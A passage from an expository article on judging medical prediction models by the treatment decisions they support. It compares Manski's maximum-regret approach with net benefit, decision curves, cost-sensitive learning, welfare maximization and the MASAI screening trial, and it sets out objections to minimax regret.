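| Logit | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Classifier | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Group rates | 0.28 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

A doctor without data would treat groups 2 and 3 and wait with groups 0 and 1, for a maximum regret of 0.20. If she uses a single threshold for all groups, her maximum regret is higher than that with every predictor, including the correct one. (For group rates it is exactly 0.30, which the grid rounds down to 0.28.) Giving each group its own threshold reduces maximum regret to zero for the correct model, but only to 0.20 for the overall rate and the line, which is no better than ignoring the data. The logit model's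 maximum regret stays above 0.20.

### Assuming that risk rises

The doctor may be willing to assume that the risk never falls as the group number goes up. This assumption leaves 10,626 of the 194,481 states, about 5%, and rules out all the states where a dip in the middle makes the straight line perform badly. With U_B at 0.5, it lowers the line's limit maximum regret from 0.34 to 0.08 and the logit model's from 0.31 to 0.05. Both models are still wrong in most of the remaining states, but they seldom put a group on the wrong side of 50% when its risk is far from 50%.

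With 40 patients, the logit model has the same maximum regret as the group rates, 0.04. A doctor with this little data therefore doesn't increase maximum regret by using a wrong model whose general shape is right.

Cut-offs that vary by group can also make up for what a model leaves out. The overall rate ignores the group number, and with a cut-off of 50% its maximum regret is 0.25. With cut-offs of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% for groups 0 to 3, its maximum regret falls to 0.08. If half of all patients are ill, the doctor now treats groups 2 and 3 and waits with the other two, which is sensible if she is sure that risk rises with the group number. These cut-offs differ from the textbook 50% because they take account of the group number, which the prediction ignores. This is the strongest argument for choosing the model and the cut-offs together.

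The same assumption helps a doctor who has no data, although Dominitz and Manski leave that benchmark at 0.50 and 0.20. With U_B at 0.5, she could treat groups 2 and 3 and wait with groups 0 and 1. She cannot be wrong about both pairs, because group 2 would then be healthier than group 1, so her maximum regret is 0.25. With unequal welfare, the same rule has a maximum regret of 0.10. The line's 0.08 is only slightly better than that, and a correct model with a single cut-off has a maximum regret of 0.15, which is worse than having no data.

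### Why a small sample can beat an unlimited one

In the first table, the straight line has a smaller maximum regret with 40 patients than with unlimited data. Sampling error can help a doctor whose model or cut-off is bad. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a doctor whose model of each group's risk is correct, but who treats when the estimated risk is above 10% instead of 50%. If a group's true risk is 15%, with unlimited data she always treats that group, and the expected loss is 0.35 per patient. With data on ten patients, she treats only if at least two were ill, which happens in 46% of samples, so the expected loss is 0.16.

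The line can also have lower expected regret with less data. When the risks are 95%, 5%, 5% and 100%, the line fitted to unlimited data falls just on the wrong side of 50% for three of the four groups. With 40 patients, the line varies from sample to sample and often falls on the right side. By a normal approximation, this lowers the expected regret from 0.34 to about 0.23.

Dominitz and Manski conjecture that random variation between samples sometimes has the same effect as deliberate randomization, which can lower maximum regret, as in the earlier coin example. This does not justify collecting less data, because a doctor who knows that her model is unreliable could flip the coin herself, or use the group rates, which bring the maximum regret down to 0.04 with the same 40 patients. The figures for the four wrong models are a little rough because only 50 samples were simulated per state,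 but the resulting error tends to make a maximum too high, so it does not explain why those figures are lower than the limit.

### From four groups to clinical models

The computation shows that even a model fitted to unlimited data can lead to worse decisions than a coin flip. It uses no patient data, however, so it does not show how wrong clinical models are. It also counts its worst states as much as any others, though few doctors would think it possible that 95% of one age group and 5% of the next have a disease. The line's regret falls from 0.34 to 0.08 when risk has to rise with age, which suggests that most of it comes from such states.

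Clinical researchers can also let a predictor's effect follow a curve when a straight line fits badly. Hoessly fits two logit models to data on seriously ill patients from the SUPPORT study. One uses only age and blood pressure, and the other adds seven predictors and allows curves for age, blood pressure and kidney function. At thresholds between about 10% and 23%, a doctor using the simple model would do worse than one who treated everybody, because the share of patients who have the outcome is higher than the threshold even among those with predicted risks below it. The richer model mostly avoids this. So a wrong model can be worse than no model for real patients too, and Hoessly found this by counting outcomes on either side of the threshold, without listing any states of nature.

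The good results for group rates, however, depend on having only four groups. With many covariates, most groups contain too few patients for group rates to work well, and the doctor has to choose among wrong models. Dominitz and Manski have not computed that case, and they name running time as the main obstacle. They also searched only for cut-offs for models already fitted by the usual criteria. They say they are now working on choosing the model and its cut-offs together to minimize maximum regret.

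## Other ways to score predictions by the decisions they lead to

Many researchers who think predictions should serve decisions do not use maximum regret. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied whether judges could make better bail decisions with machine predictions of how defendants would behave if released. They concluded that "Good predictors do not necessarily improve decisions." Dominitz and Manski welcome the remark but criticize them for proposing no framework for acting on it.

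Other researchers have also proposed ways to score predictions by the decisions they lead to. Their methods differ from Manski's in whether they score accuracy or patients' welfare, and in the range of cases they cover.

| Method | What it scores | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate, AUC | Accuracy | One test sample |
| Mean squared error | Accuracy | All samples from one population |
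| Net benefit | Welfare | One test sample |
| Training on decision loss | Welfare | One training sample |
| Empirical welfare maximization | Welfare, compared with the best rule on a list | All samples from a wide range of populations |
| Randomized trial of care guided by predictions | What happens to patients | One group of patients |
| Maximum regret | Welfare, compared with the best possible choice | All samples from every population considered possible |

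### Net benefit

Medical researchers who want to score welfare mostly use *net benefit*. It follows from the welfare model of the earlier sections. Suppose a hospital would otherwise watch all its patients, and a model now flags some of them for aggressive treatment. On Manski's scale, each flagged patient who is ill (a *true positive*) gains U_B, because untreated illness scores 0. Each flagged patient who is healthy (a *false positive*) loses 1 − U_B. If there are N patients, the average gain over surveillance for everyone is

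gain = [U_B × (true positives) − (1 − U_B) × (false positives)] / N

Dividing by U_B, and writing t for the threshold 1 − U_B, gives

net benefit = gain / U_B = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N × t/(1 − t)

For the surgeon with a threshold of 10%, a needless operation counts one-ninth as much as a cancer found. Half of her patients have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk. If she operates on the higher-risk half, 7.5% of all her patients are true positives and 42.5% are false positives, so the net benefit is 0.075 − 0.425/9, or 0.028. This is equivalent to finding 28 cancers per 1,000 patients with no needless operations. Multiplying by U_B (0.9) gives the gain in welfare, 0.025 per patient.

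In any one population, a rule's regret equals U_B times the gap between its net benefit and that of the best possible rule. The best rule is unknown, but its net benefit cancels out when a researcher compares two models, so the model with the higher net benefit also has the lower regret. A researcher who reports net benefit measures it only in the state of nature that produced the test patients, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in other states.

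*Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces the formula to 1884, when the philosopher C. S. Peirce published it in a note on how to score predictions.

### Decision curves

A researcher who builds a model for many doctors does not know their thresholds, so in 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed calculating net benefit at every threshold and plotting the results as a *decision curve*. The graph also has reference lines for treating everyone and for treating nobody, and treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The table gives a few points on the curves for two models from the section on classical measures. Model 1 predicts a 9% risk for all the surgeon's patients. Model 2 predicts 0% for the lower-risk half and 30% for the higher-risk half.

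| Treatment threshold | Operate on everyone | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 7% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0 | −0.031 |

Model 1 never beats both reference lines, because a surgeon who uses it operates on either everyone or nobody. Model 2 beats both at thresholds between 5% and 15%, but at 20% it is worse than having no model.

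The heights of a decision curve at different thresholds are not comparable. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the curve sets the value of a true positive to 1 at every threshold. On Manski's scale that value is U_B, which falls as the threshold rises, so a net benefit of 0.02 is worth 0.018 in welfare at a threshold of 10% and 0.010 at 50%.

### What critics say about decision curves

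In *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to adding up net benefit across different kinds of patients. In their example, each of two groups has 100,000 people, half of them ill. Treatment raises an ill patient's quality of life from 34 to 94 points out of 100 in the first group, but only from 34 to 79 in the second. Needless treatment does 4 points of harm in the first group and 3 in the second, so the threshold is 6.25% in both.

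The model detects 90% of ill people in the first group and 98% in the second, and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people in each. Its overall net benefit is 0.4693, against 0.4667 for treating everyone, so a decision curve ranks the model higher. But average quality of life is slightly lower with the model (91.49) than with treating everyone (91.50). The rankings differ because net benefit counts every true positive as 1, although finding an ill patient is worth 60 points in the first group and 45 in the second.

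The results for the separate groups matter more than the overall difference of a hundredth of a point, which is too small to matter to any hospital. With the model, patients in the first group lose 1.04 points on average and patients in the second gain 1.02. A hospital that treated everyone in the first group and used the model only in the second would do better than either policy by about half a point per patient. Wang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to calculate net benefit by subgroup when the value of treatment may vary, and to take opposite results as a warning. They cite the opposing view of Vickers and colleagues, who would start with the whole population and want compelling evidence before anyone draws different conclusions for different subgroups, because studies often have little data on each.

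A second objection, made by Liu, Wei and Lehmann (2023) in *Applicability Area*, is that a decision curve holds the share of patients with the disease fixed, although this share varies within a hospital and even more between hospitals. For example, the cancer test from the section on test samples has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. By their formulas, at the surgeon's threshold of 10%, the test is worth using if between 2.7% and 31% of patients have cancer. Below that range she does better to operate on nobody, and above it to operate on everyone. The test is therefore worth using at the hospital where 20% of patients have cancer, but not at the clinic where 2% do.

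Liu and colleagues add up such ranges over all cut-offs to get a model's "applicability area". Among 40 models they fitted to a set of diabetes records, the one with the largest area ranked only 23rd by AUC. Their method partly meets Dominitz and Manski's demand that researchers consider all the populations in which someone might use a prediction. But it varies only the share of ill patients and holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is unsafe, as the sepsis model at Michigan shows. It also counts a tiny gain the same as a large one.

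Some decisions, such as how soon to see a patient again, involve more than two options. In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) extend the measure to models that inform a continuum of decisions.

### Which measures researchers should report

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a long review that Vickers co-authored, assesses 32 performance measures against two criteria. The first is that a model with the true probabilities gets the best expected score. The second is that the measure clearly assesses either statistical quality or value for decisions and, if it assesses value for decisions, properly accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score, a popular average of sensitivity and positive predictive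 value, meets neither. The F1 score ignores healthy patients whom a model classifies correctly.

They recommend reporting the AUC, a plot of predicted against observed risks, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of how the predictions are spread among ill and healthy patients. They argue that good scores on the statistical measures never justify claiming that a model can help with decisions. Dominitz and Manski would agree with that, but not with keeping the AUC, because they know of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs the choice of a treatment. Their reason is that sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose illness status is already known, while a doctor needs the probability of illness given what she can observe. The two positions are compatible if the AUC serves only to show a developer how well a model separates the ill from the healthy.

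Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the choice of a threshold with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to decide between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries judged thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable. At 5%, a doctor accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each cancer treated properly, and at 40%, up to three for every two cancers.

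Many researchers instead choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a criterion known as the Youden index. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this implicitly sets the threshold equal to the share of patients who are ill. In their sample, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour, so the implied threshold is 49%, higher than any the clinicians considered reasonable.

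Researchers don't seem to follow this advice much, at least in cardiac surgery. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in that specialty, found that they seldom calculate decision curves. In a comparison using a large national database, machine learning gave a modest gain in net benefit over the established risk score. For most published models in the field, the review found no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

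### Putting the costs into the fitting

Net benefit scores a finished model. In *cost-sensitive learning*, the researcher takes account of the harms of the two mistakes earlier, when fitting a model or choosing its cut-off. One way is to weight the training data. Elkan, who derived the treatment threshold for machine learning in 2001, also worked out the weights. If a program predicts "ill" whenever its estimate is above one half, the researcher can make its decisions match a threshold of t by counting each healthy patient in the training data t/(1 − t) times. For the surgeon, whose threshold is 10%, each healthy patient counts one-ninth as much as an ill one.

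For the surgeon, this gives the same result as balancing rare outcomes, because one in ten of her patients has cancer and her threshold also happens to be 10%. But Elkan's weight depends on the harm of surgery, not on how rare the disease is, so it would still be one-ninth if only 2% of her patients had cancer.

Even so, Elkan advised researchers to estimate probabilities from the unaltered data and then apply the threshold. Doctors with different thresholds can use the same probability, whereas a weighted model has one threshold built in.

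When no threshold can correct a model's errors, a researcher may do better to choose the coefficients whose treatment decisions would have done the least harm in the training data, instead of those that predict best. In the previous section's example, with risks of 95%, 5%, 5% and 100% in the four groups and a threshold of 50%, the least-squares line gave an average loss of 0.34. A steeper line that crosses 50% just before the last group would lead the doctor to treat only that group. She would then be wrong only about the first group, and the average loss would be 0.11. This line predicts the risks worse than the least-squares line, and a doctor with another threshold should not use it.

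Operations researchers call the two approaches *estimate-then-optimize* and *integrated estimation and optimization*. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that if the model is correct and there are enough data, regret is less likely to exceed any given level with estimate-then-optimize than with the integrated approach. Regret shrinks to zero under both approaches as the sample grows, so their ranking depends on how efficiently they use the data. Maximum likelihood is the most efficient method for a correct model in large samples.

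That left a gap, because a model that is wrong by a hair would count as wrong. In the 2025 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues therefore split the regret into three parts according to how fast each shrinks with the sample size n:

- The first part remains however much data there is. In the example with four groups, it is 0.34 for the least-squares line and 0.11 for the line fitted to the decision. The integrated approach never has the larger one.
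- The second part varies from sample to sample and shrinks like 1/√n. For the integrated approach it is zero.
- The third part shrinks like 1/n, and here ordinary estimation has the advantage if the model is correct or nearly so.

If the model is clearly wrong, the first part is much larger than the others and the integrated approach does better. If the model is nearly right, the first two parts are close to zero, and ordinary estimation produces fewer very large regrets than the integrated approach.

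These theorems apply to decisions that can vary smoothly, such as how much stock a shop should order or how to divide money among investments. A doctor who either treats or waits has no options in between, so the theorems are only a guide to what she should expect.

The 2025 paper defines regret against the best decision under the true distribution, as Dominitz and Manski do, which is why a wrong model leaves a loss that never disappears. They mistakenly write that this work measures regret against the best decision within a possibly wrong family of models. The larger difference is that Elmachtoub and colleagues compare the two approaches in one true state of nature at a time, without looking for the worst one.

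### Choosing the treatment rule directly

A researcher can also choose a treatment rule without first predicting illness. In 2018, Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed starting from a list of rules, such as "treat everyone above a certain age," with one rule for each possible age. The researcher estimates from the data how well patients would fare under each rule and picks the one with the best estimate. This method is called *empirical welfare maximization*.

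Welfare is easy to estimate in Manski's problem because treatment does not change who is ill and U_B is known. A researcher who learns whether a past patient was ill can therefore work out how that patient would have fared under either option. The rule with the highest estimated welfare is the one with the highest net benefit in the data.

Kitagawa and Tetenov use randomized trials to address a harder problem, in which each person's outcome is known only for the treatment that person received. If a trial assigned treatment by a fair coin, about half the people received the treatment that a given rule would have chosen. Their average outcome is an estimate of how everyone would fare under the rule. If the chances were unequal, the researcher gives more weight to people who received a treatment that was unlikely for them. Kitagawa and Tetenov applied the method to an American job-training experiment,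 to decide whom to offer training based on their education and past earnings.

They also proved that, averaged over samples, the welfare lost by following the chosen rule is at most a constant times √(v/n), where n is the sample size and v measures how varied the rules on the list are. The bound holds for every population in which outcomes are limited in size and everyone had some chance of each treatment. No other method can guarantee a smaller loss, except by improving the constant. In 2021 Susan Athey and Stefan Wager proved similar guarantees for data collected outside trials. Their method estimates both each person's chance of being treated and their expected outcomes, so errors in one estimate matter less when the other is accurate.

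Kitagawa and Tetenov also use maximum regret, but they compare the chosen rule with the best rule on the list, while Dominitz and Manski compare it with the best treatment for each kind of patient. Suppose the list for the four groups contains only the rules that a straight line can produce. The best of them treats only the last group. It has no regret by Kitagawa and Tetenov's measure, but a regret of 0.11 by Dominitz and Manski's.

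The right measure depends on where the list comes from. If a law forbids doctors to use a patient's race, or a hospital can operate on only one patient in ten, nobody could follow the ideal rule, so it makes little sense to count the distance from it as a failure. Athey and Wager have such limits in mind when they discuss budgets, fairness and simplicity. If the researcher chose straight lines for convenience, the restricted measure leaves out the loss from that choice, which may be the largest loss. A longer list brings the two measures closer together, but it also raises v, and with it the risk of picking a rule that only looked good in the sample. Eric Mbakop and Max Tabord-Meehan suggested in 2021 that researchers use a penalty on complicated lists to choose the list's length.

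Both sides score a decision by what happens to the patient. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, propose also counting what would have happened under the other decision. For example, a judge who detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble has burdened that person without preventing a crime. Researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person. Koch and Imai prove that, where treatment is as good as random among similar people, researchers can estimate such a score only if it is a sum of separate terms for each possible outcome. They also find that these additive scores can lead to different recommendations from the standard ones when there are more than two options, so there is little reason to adopt them for the choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, which has only two.

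### Predictions for doctors whose thresholds are unknown

A published risk calculator has to work for doctors with different treatment thresholds. Mean squared error is twice the regret averaged over all thresholds. Some computer scientists want a guarantee for each doctor rather than an average, and have looked for a form of calibration that provides one without requiring every predicted probability to be right.

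Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed *decision calibration* in 2021. A model is decision-calibrated for a set of decision makers if, for each of them, the average welfare its predictions imply equals the average welfare she achieves by acting on them. With two treatments, this holds if the average prediction is right among the patients she treats and among those she does not. Suppose a model predicts 3% for half of a surgeon's lower-risk patients and 7% for the other half, when all of them have a risk of 5%, and correctly predicts 15% for her higher-risk patients, who are as numerous as the lower-risk ones. The model fails the ordinary test of calibration, but it is decision-calibrated for a surgeon with a threshold of 10%, because she waits with all the lower-risk patients and their predictions average 5%. It is not decision-calibrated for a surgeon with a threshold of 6%, because she waits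 only with the patients given a prediction of 3%, whose risk is 5%.

In 2023, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues studied a forecaster who makes predictions for patients one at a time and learns each outcome before the next prediction. They compare each doctor who relies on the forecasts with the better of two fixed policies, treating everyone and treating nobody, and score the forecaster by the doctor who does worst in this comparison. A good forecaster's decision curve therefore never falls far below the reference line for either policy. The researchers show that the worst doctor's total loss relative to the better policy need not grow faster than the square root of the number of patients, even if an adversary chooses who is ill. Others had already proved that no forecaster can guarantee such slow growth in the ordinary calibration error.

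The comparison is easy to pass, because a forecaster who predicted the overall illness rate for every patient would pass it in a stable population. Dominitz and Manski add that such work concerns regret over the outcomes that occurred, whereas theirs concerns expected regret before the data arrive.

Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona came closer to Dominitz and Manski's problem in 2023 by asking which cut-off a doctor should use if she suspects that the predictions are off by some amount. They choose the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret over all predictors with that much error, which can differ from the textbook threshold. Suppose the surgeon thinks that the true risk may be up to 15 percentage points above or below any prediction. A patient with a predicted risk of 5% may then have a true risk anywhere from 0% to 20%. Operating could lose at most 0.10, which happens if the true risk is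 0%, and waiting could lose at most the same amount, which happens if it is 20%. The surgeon should therefore operate above a predicted risk of 5%, although her threshold is 10%. Dominitz and Manski cite this work as a rare exception to the neglect of expected regret, but object that its version of regret can be negative.

### Testing the decisions themselves

Doctors may not act on a model's predictions as expected, however a researcher fits and scores the model. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman makes this point about explanations, the notes that some programs give with their predictions to show which features of a case mattered. She argues that designers should first say which decision the explanations are meant to improve, and then work out how much an ideal decision maker could gain from knowing the details of each case. For the surgeon,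 who would otherwise treat all her patients alike, the gain from knowing each patient's risk group is 0.025. If the possible gain is small, researchers can learn little about explanations from a study in which they made no difference. If it is large, Hullman recommends a randomized experiment to find out how much of it people achieve.

Researchers in Sweden ran such an experiment, called MASAI, on breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly divided about 106,000 women who came for screening into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, a computer program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.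 The researchers then counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with the program, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers aimed to show that the program would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it met that standard. In earlier results from the trial, radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

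The program found more cancers with no more false alarms, so it has the higher net benefit at any threshold for calling a woman back, as long as each cancer found is worth finding. That condition is uncertain, because the program found 76 more cancers at screening but had only 11 fewer interval cancers, in groups of almost equal size. Most of the other 65 would either have been found at a later screening, so the women gained time, or never have caused symptoms, so the women were treated unnecessarily. Finding harmless cancers also raises the sensitivity, which is calculated from the cancers found. It takes longer follow-up to tell harmless cancers from those that were only found earlier, and a welfare score would have to count them differently.

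A doctor who follows Manski and Tetenov's rule of choosing whichever option did better would adopt the program without asking whether the difference in interval cancers was significant. The researchers' test leads to the same choice, because they made the familiar practice the default but allowed the program to do worse by up to a set margin. If the program had done slightly worse on interval cancers and still saved 44% of the readings, the two approaches could have led to different choices, and the doctor would have needed to put a value on the radiologists' time.

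Because the trial covered every step from prediction to diagnosis, it would have shown whether radiologists trusted the program too much or ignored it, which no test sample could have done. But it tested only one program, in one country with experienced radiologists and an organized screening system. The results came out almost five years after the first women enrolled, and developers replace their software much faster than that. A hospital with a newer version has to decide whether the trial still applies, and a decision curve from its own recent mammograms would be a quicker check than another trial.

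## Objections to maximum regret

Many people's first doubt about maximum regret is that it scores a rule by the population where the rule's regret is largest, and that population may not exist. By contrast, a decision curve describes the patients in a test sample, and a trial describes the people who took part.

### When the worst state is implausible

The surgeon whose threshold is 10% and who knows the result for one earlier patient can either operate only if that patient's tumour was malignant or ignore the result. The table gives the maximum regret of each policy for different ranges of malignancy rates that she might consider possible.

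| Policy | 0% to 100% | 0% to 25% | 0% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the one observation | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wait with everyone | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If any rate is possible, following the observation looks like a bad policy because its regret is high when 55% of tumours are malignant. A surgeon who is sure that the rate is no higher than 20% can ignore that case. Her worst case is a rate of 20%, where she wrongly waits in 80% of samples and loses 0.10 each time, and following the observation is now the best of the three policies. It stops being the best once the upper limit on the rate passes about 23%, so two surgeons who disagree only about whether a rate of 25% is believable should choose different policies.

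Manski responds to the objection that the worst cases are implausible by restricting the state space to what the decision maker finds credible. This can matter a great deal, as it did for the straight-line model when risk could only rise with the group number. The decision maker must still judge which states are credible, but colleagues can see and dispute that judgement. The calculation also shows which state produced the maximum, so the surgeon can consider whether she finds that state credible.

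A harder problem is that a state space either includes a rate or excludes it. If the space stops at 20%, a rate of 20% counts in full and a rate of 21% is ignored, but most people grow doubtful gradually as the rate rises. Expressing that gradual doubt requires putting weights on the possible rates.

### Weighing the states with a prior

A Bayesian supplies the weights, and her weights before she sees the data are called her *prior*. For example, three surgeons could share a threshold of 10% but have priors that carry as much information as 2, 10 and 20 earlier patients, with one cancer case in each group.

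| Prior is worth | Average belief before | After one benign tumour | After one malignant tumour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cancer in 2 patients | 50% | 33% | 67% | Operates either way |
| 1 cancer in 10 patients | 10% | 9.1% | 18% | Follows the observation |
| 1 cancer in 20 patients | 5% | 4.8% | 9.5% | Waits either way |

Most research on medical decisions takes this approach. In 1999 the health economist Karl Claxton argued that statistical inference is irrelevant to deciding which treatment a health system should provide. The system should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit on current evidence, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, because patients lose health while the system waits for significance. Uncertainty matters for the separate question of whether to collect more data.

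Suppose the doctor who hears that the risk is "20 to 40 percent" gives every value in the range equal weight. Her average belief is 30%, which is below her threshold of 35%, so she waits. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the true figure is above 35%, in which case waiting is wrong and loses 0.025 on average. Perfect information would therefore be worth about 0.006 per patient to her, and a study that costs more than that is a waste. This value is the regret of waiting averaged over her prior. The maximum regret of waiting is 0.05, eight times as large.

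Claxton and Manski agree that significance tests should not settle treatment choices, but they disagree about the prior. Manski finds the Bayesian approach compelling for anyone who can put a credible distribution on the states, but he regards such a distribution as a form of knowledge that a doctor may not have. He repeats a warning from James Berger, himself a leading Bayesian, that a Bayesian analysis with an inappropriate prior can be "terrible in a practical sense", and complains that advocates in medicine tend to omit it. His example is a standard textbook on economic evaluation, co-written by Claxton, which describes the choice of distribution as "not at all arbitrary" if the analyst follows standard methods. Manski objects that the book doesn't explain how to justify a particular distribution or warn that the choice may strongly affect the decision. The example of the three surgeons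 above supports him, at least for small samples. With a few hundred patients, all three would usually make the same choice.

A Bayesian can answer that users of maximum regret have priors too, though strange ones. Manski himself has shown that a doctor who knows only a range for the probability of illness, and who must treat similar patients alike, acts under minimax regret as if the true probability were the midpoint of the range. Under maximin, she acts as if it were the upper end. If the range is 20% to 40% and the treatment threshold is 35%, she would wait under minimax regret and prescribe under maximin.

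The point also holds for samples. Under certain mathematical conditions, the minimax-regret rule is also a best rule for a Bayesian with the *least favourable* prior, which spreads its weight over the states where the rule's regret is largest. For a threshold of one half and a single observation, this prior puts half its weight on an illness probability of 25% and half on 75%. With three observations, the two values move to 32% and 68%. The prior therefore changes with the sample size, but a person's beliefs about a disease should not depend on how many patients she is about to observe.

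The defence is that the least favourable prior is only a by-product of the calculation, and the doctor need not believe it. Minimizing maximum regret limits her expected loss in every state, whereas a Bayesian with a mistaken prior has no such limit. The third surgeon in the table, for example, waits whatever she observes. She does very well if she is right that cancer is rare, but if every tumour is malignant, each of her patients loses 0.90.

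### Before or after the data

This objection stems from an older dispute about whether to judge a rule before or after seeing the data. Suppose one researcher cultures 20 patients with sore throats and finds 8 infections. A colleague instead cultures patients until he finds 8 infections, and the eighth is in his twentieth patient. A Bayesian draws the same conclusion from either study because both found 8 infections among 20 patients.

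Someone who judges the plug-in rule before the data arrive has to treat the two studies differently, because their possible samples differ. If the true probability is 30%, the doctor wrongly prescribes in 23% of samples under the first plan and in 33% under the second. A Bayesian considers this difference irrelevant once the doctor has her sample, while a frequentist holds that a guarantee about a procedure must account for every result it could produce.

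Minimax regret depends on judging a treatment rule before seeing the data. Suppose a doctor sees 20 infections in 20 cultures and only then works out her maximum regret. An infection probability of 1% is still possible, though extremely unlikely, so if she keeps the same state space, she will choose as if she had no data. She could drop the states that the data make improbable, but then she needs a cut-off for "improbable", much like the one in a confidence interval. So she has to fix her rule in advance and keep to it. A Bayesian avoids this problem because the rule with the best average welfare beforehand also picks the best treatment after each possible sample.

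The right viewpoint probably depends on who is deciding. A panel writing a guideline, or a company choosing a method for many hospitals, is choosing a procedure, while a doctor with one patient and one data set is not. The two viewpoints can also be combined. Manski notes that a Bayesian's decisions amount to a statistical decision function, and a researcher can compute the maximum regret of any such function.

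### Adding a third treatment

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that under minimax regret a person's choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if she wouldn't choose it. Suppose a surgeon has no data and can choose surveillance, a limited operation or an extensive one. These are invented welfare scores for the two extreme states.

| Option | No tumours malignant | All tumours malignant | Maximum regret, first two options only | Maximum regret, all three |
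|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Limited operation | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Extensive operation | 0.30 | 0.70 | not offered | 0.70 |

When she can choose only between surveillance and the limited operation, she chooses surveillance. When the extensive operation becomes available, she switches to the limited one, although the extensive operation has the worst score of the three and nothing about the other two has changed. The extra option still affects her decision if she randomizes. She would give the limited operation to 43% of her patients when there are two options and to 71% when there are three, even though she would give the extensive operation to nobody.

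A defender of maximum regret would say that something relevant has changed, because if all the tumours are malignant, surveillance used to leave patients 0.30 short of the best available care and now leaves them 0.50 short. Reasonable people differ on whether that should matter to a patient who will never have the extensive operation.

The problem cannot arise in the choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment. The benchmark in each state is the better of the two treatments, whichever rules a researcher considers for choosing between them, so adding a rule never changes how the others rank. It can change their ranking under the version of regret that Kitagawa and Tetenov use, in which the benchmark is the best of the rules being considered.

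A third treatment is a problem for maximum regret only if it would be the best choice in some state, because only then does it change the benchmark. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) gives an example in which the third treatment always does exactly as well as a certain mixture of the other two. Adding it changes no benchmark and only lets a planner give everybody the same treatment instead of splitting them. Pauker and Kassirer's option of testing first is more of a problem, because testing can be the best choice at intermediate probabilities of illness.

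### Treating similar patients differently

When a planner has no data and either of two treatments might be better, minimax regret always leads the planner to split patients between them. Manski illustrates the appeal of splitting with an imaginary epidemic of "x-pox". One of two treatments saves everyone who gets it and the other saves no one, and experts think treatment b has a 70% chance of being the one that works. Giving everyone b carries a 30% chance that humanity dies out, while splitting ensures that some people survive. A planner who minimizes the maximum regret in the survival rate gives each treatment to half the population, and would do the same if the experts' figure were 95%, because the criterion doesn't use that probability.

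Splitting patients between treatments protects the population, but each patient with a sore throat either gets the antibiotic or doesn't, and may dislike having a random draw decide it. Some would also say that splitting violates the principle of "equal treatment of equals". Manski replies that giving similar people equal chances can satisfy the principle, and that democracies already accept this in jury service, draft lotteries and randomized trials. Because splitting also produces evidence, he proposes revising the shares as results come in, which he calls adaptive diversification. He suggests it for centralized systems such as Britain's National Health Service, but concedes that individual clinicians may be unwilling to randomize outside trials.

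The issue mostly goes away once there are data on the right patients. A result that Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved in 1956 implies that, when welfare is a simple average, a rule is inadmissible if it splits patients at more than one possible count of ill people. The doctor with three cultures and a threshold of 35% splits her patients only if exactly one culture is positive.

Minimax regret can also recommend treating only a fraction of patients when the data come from a different group. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk of illness exceeds 40%. She knows from a huge study that 36% of men are ill, has no data on women, and believes the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. A woman's risk is then between 26% and 46%. Under minimax regret the doctor should treat 30% of women, and more data on men would not change that.

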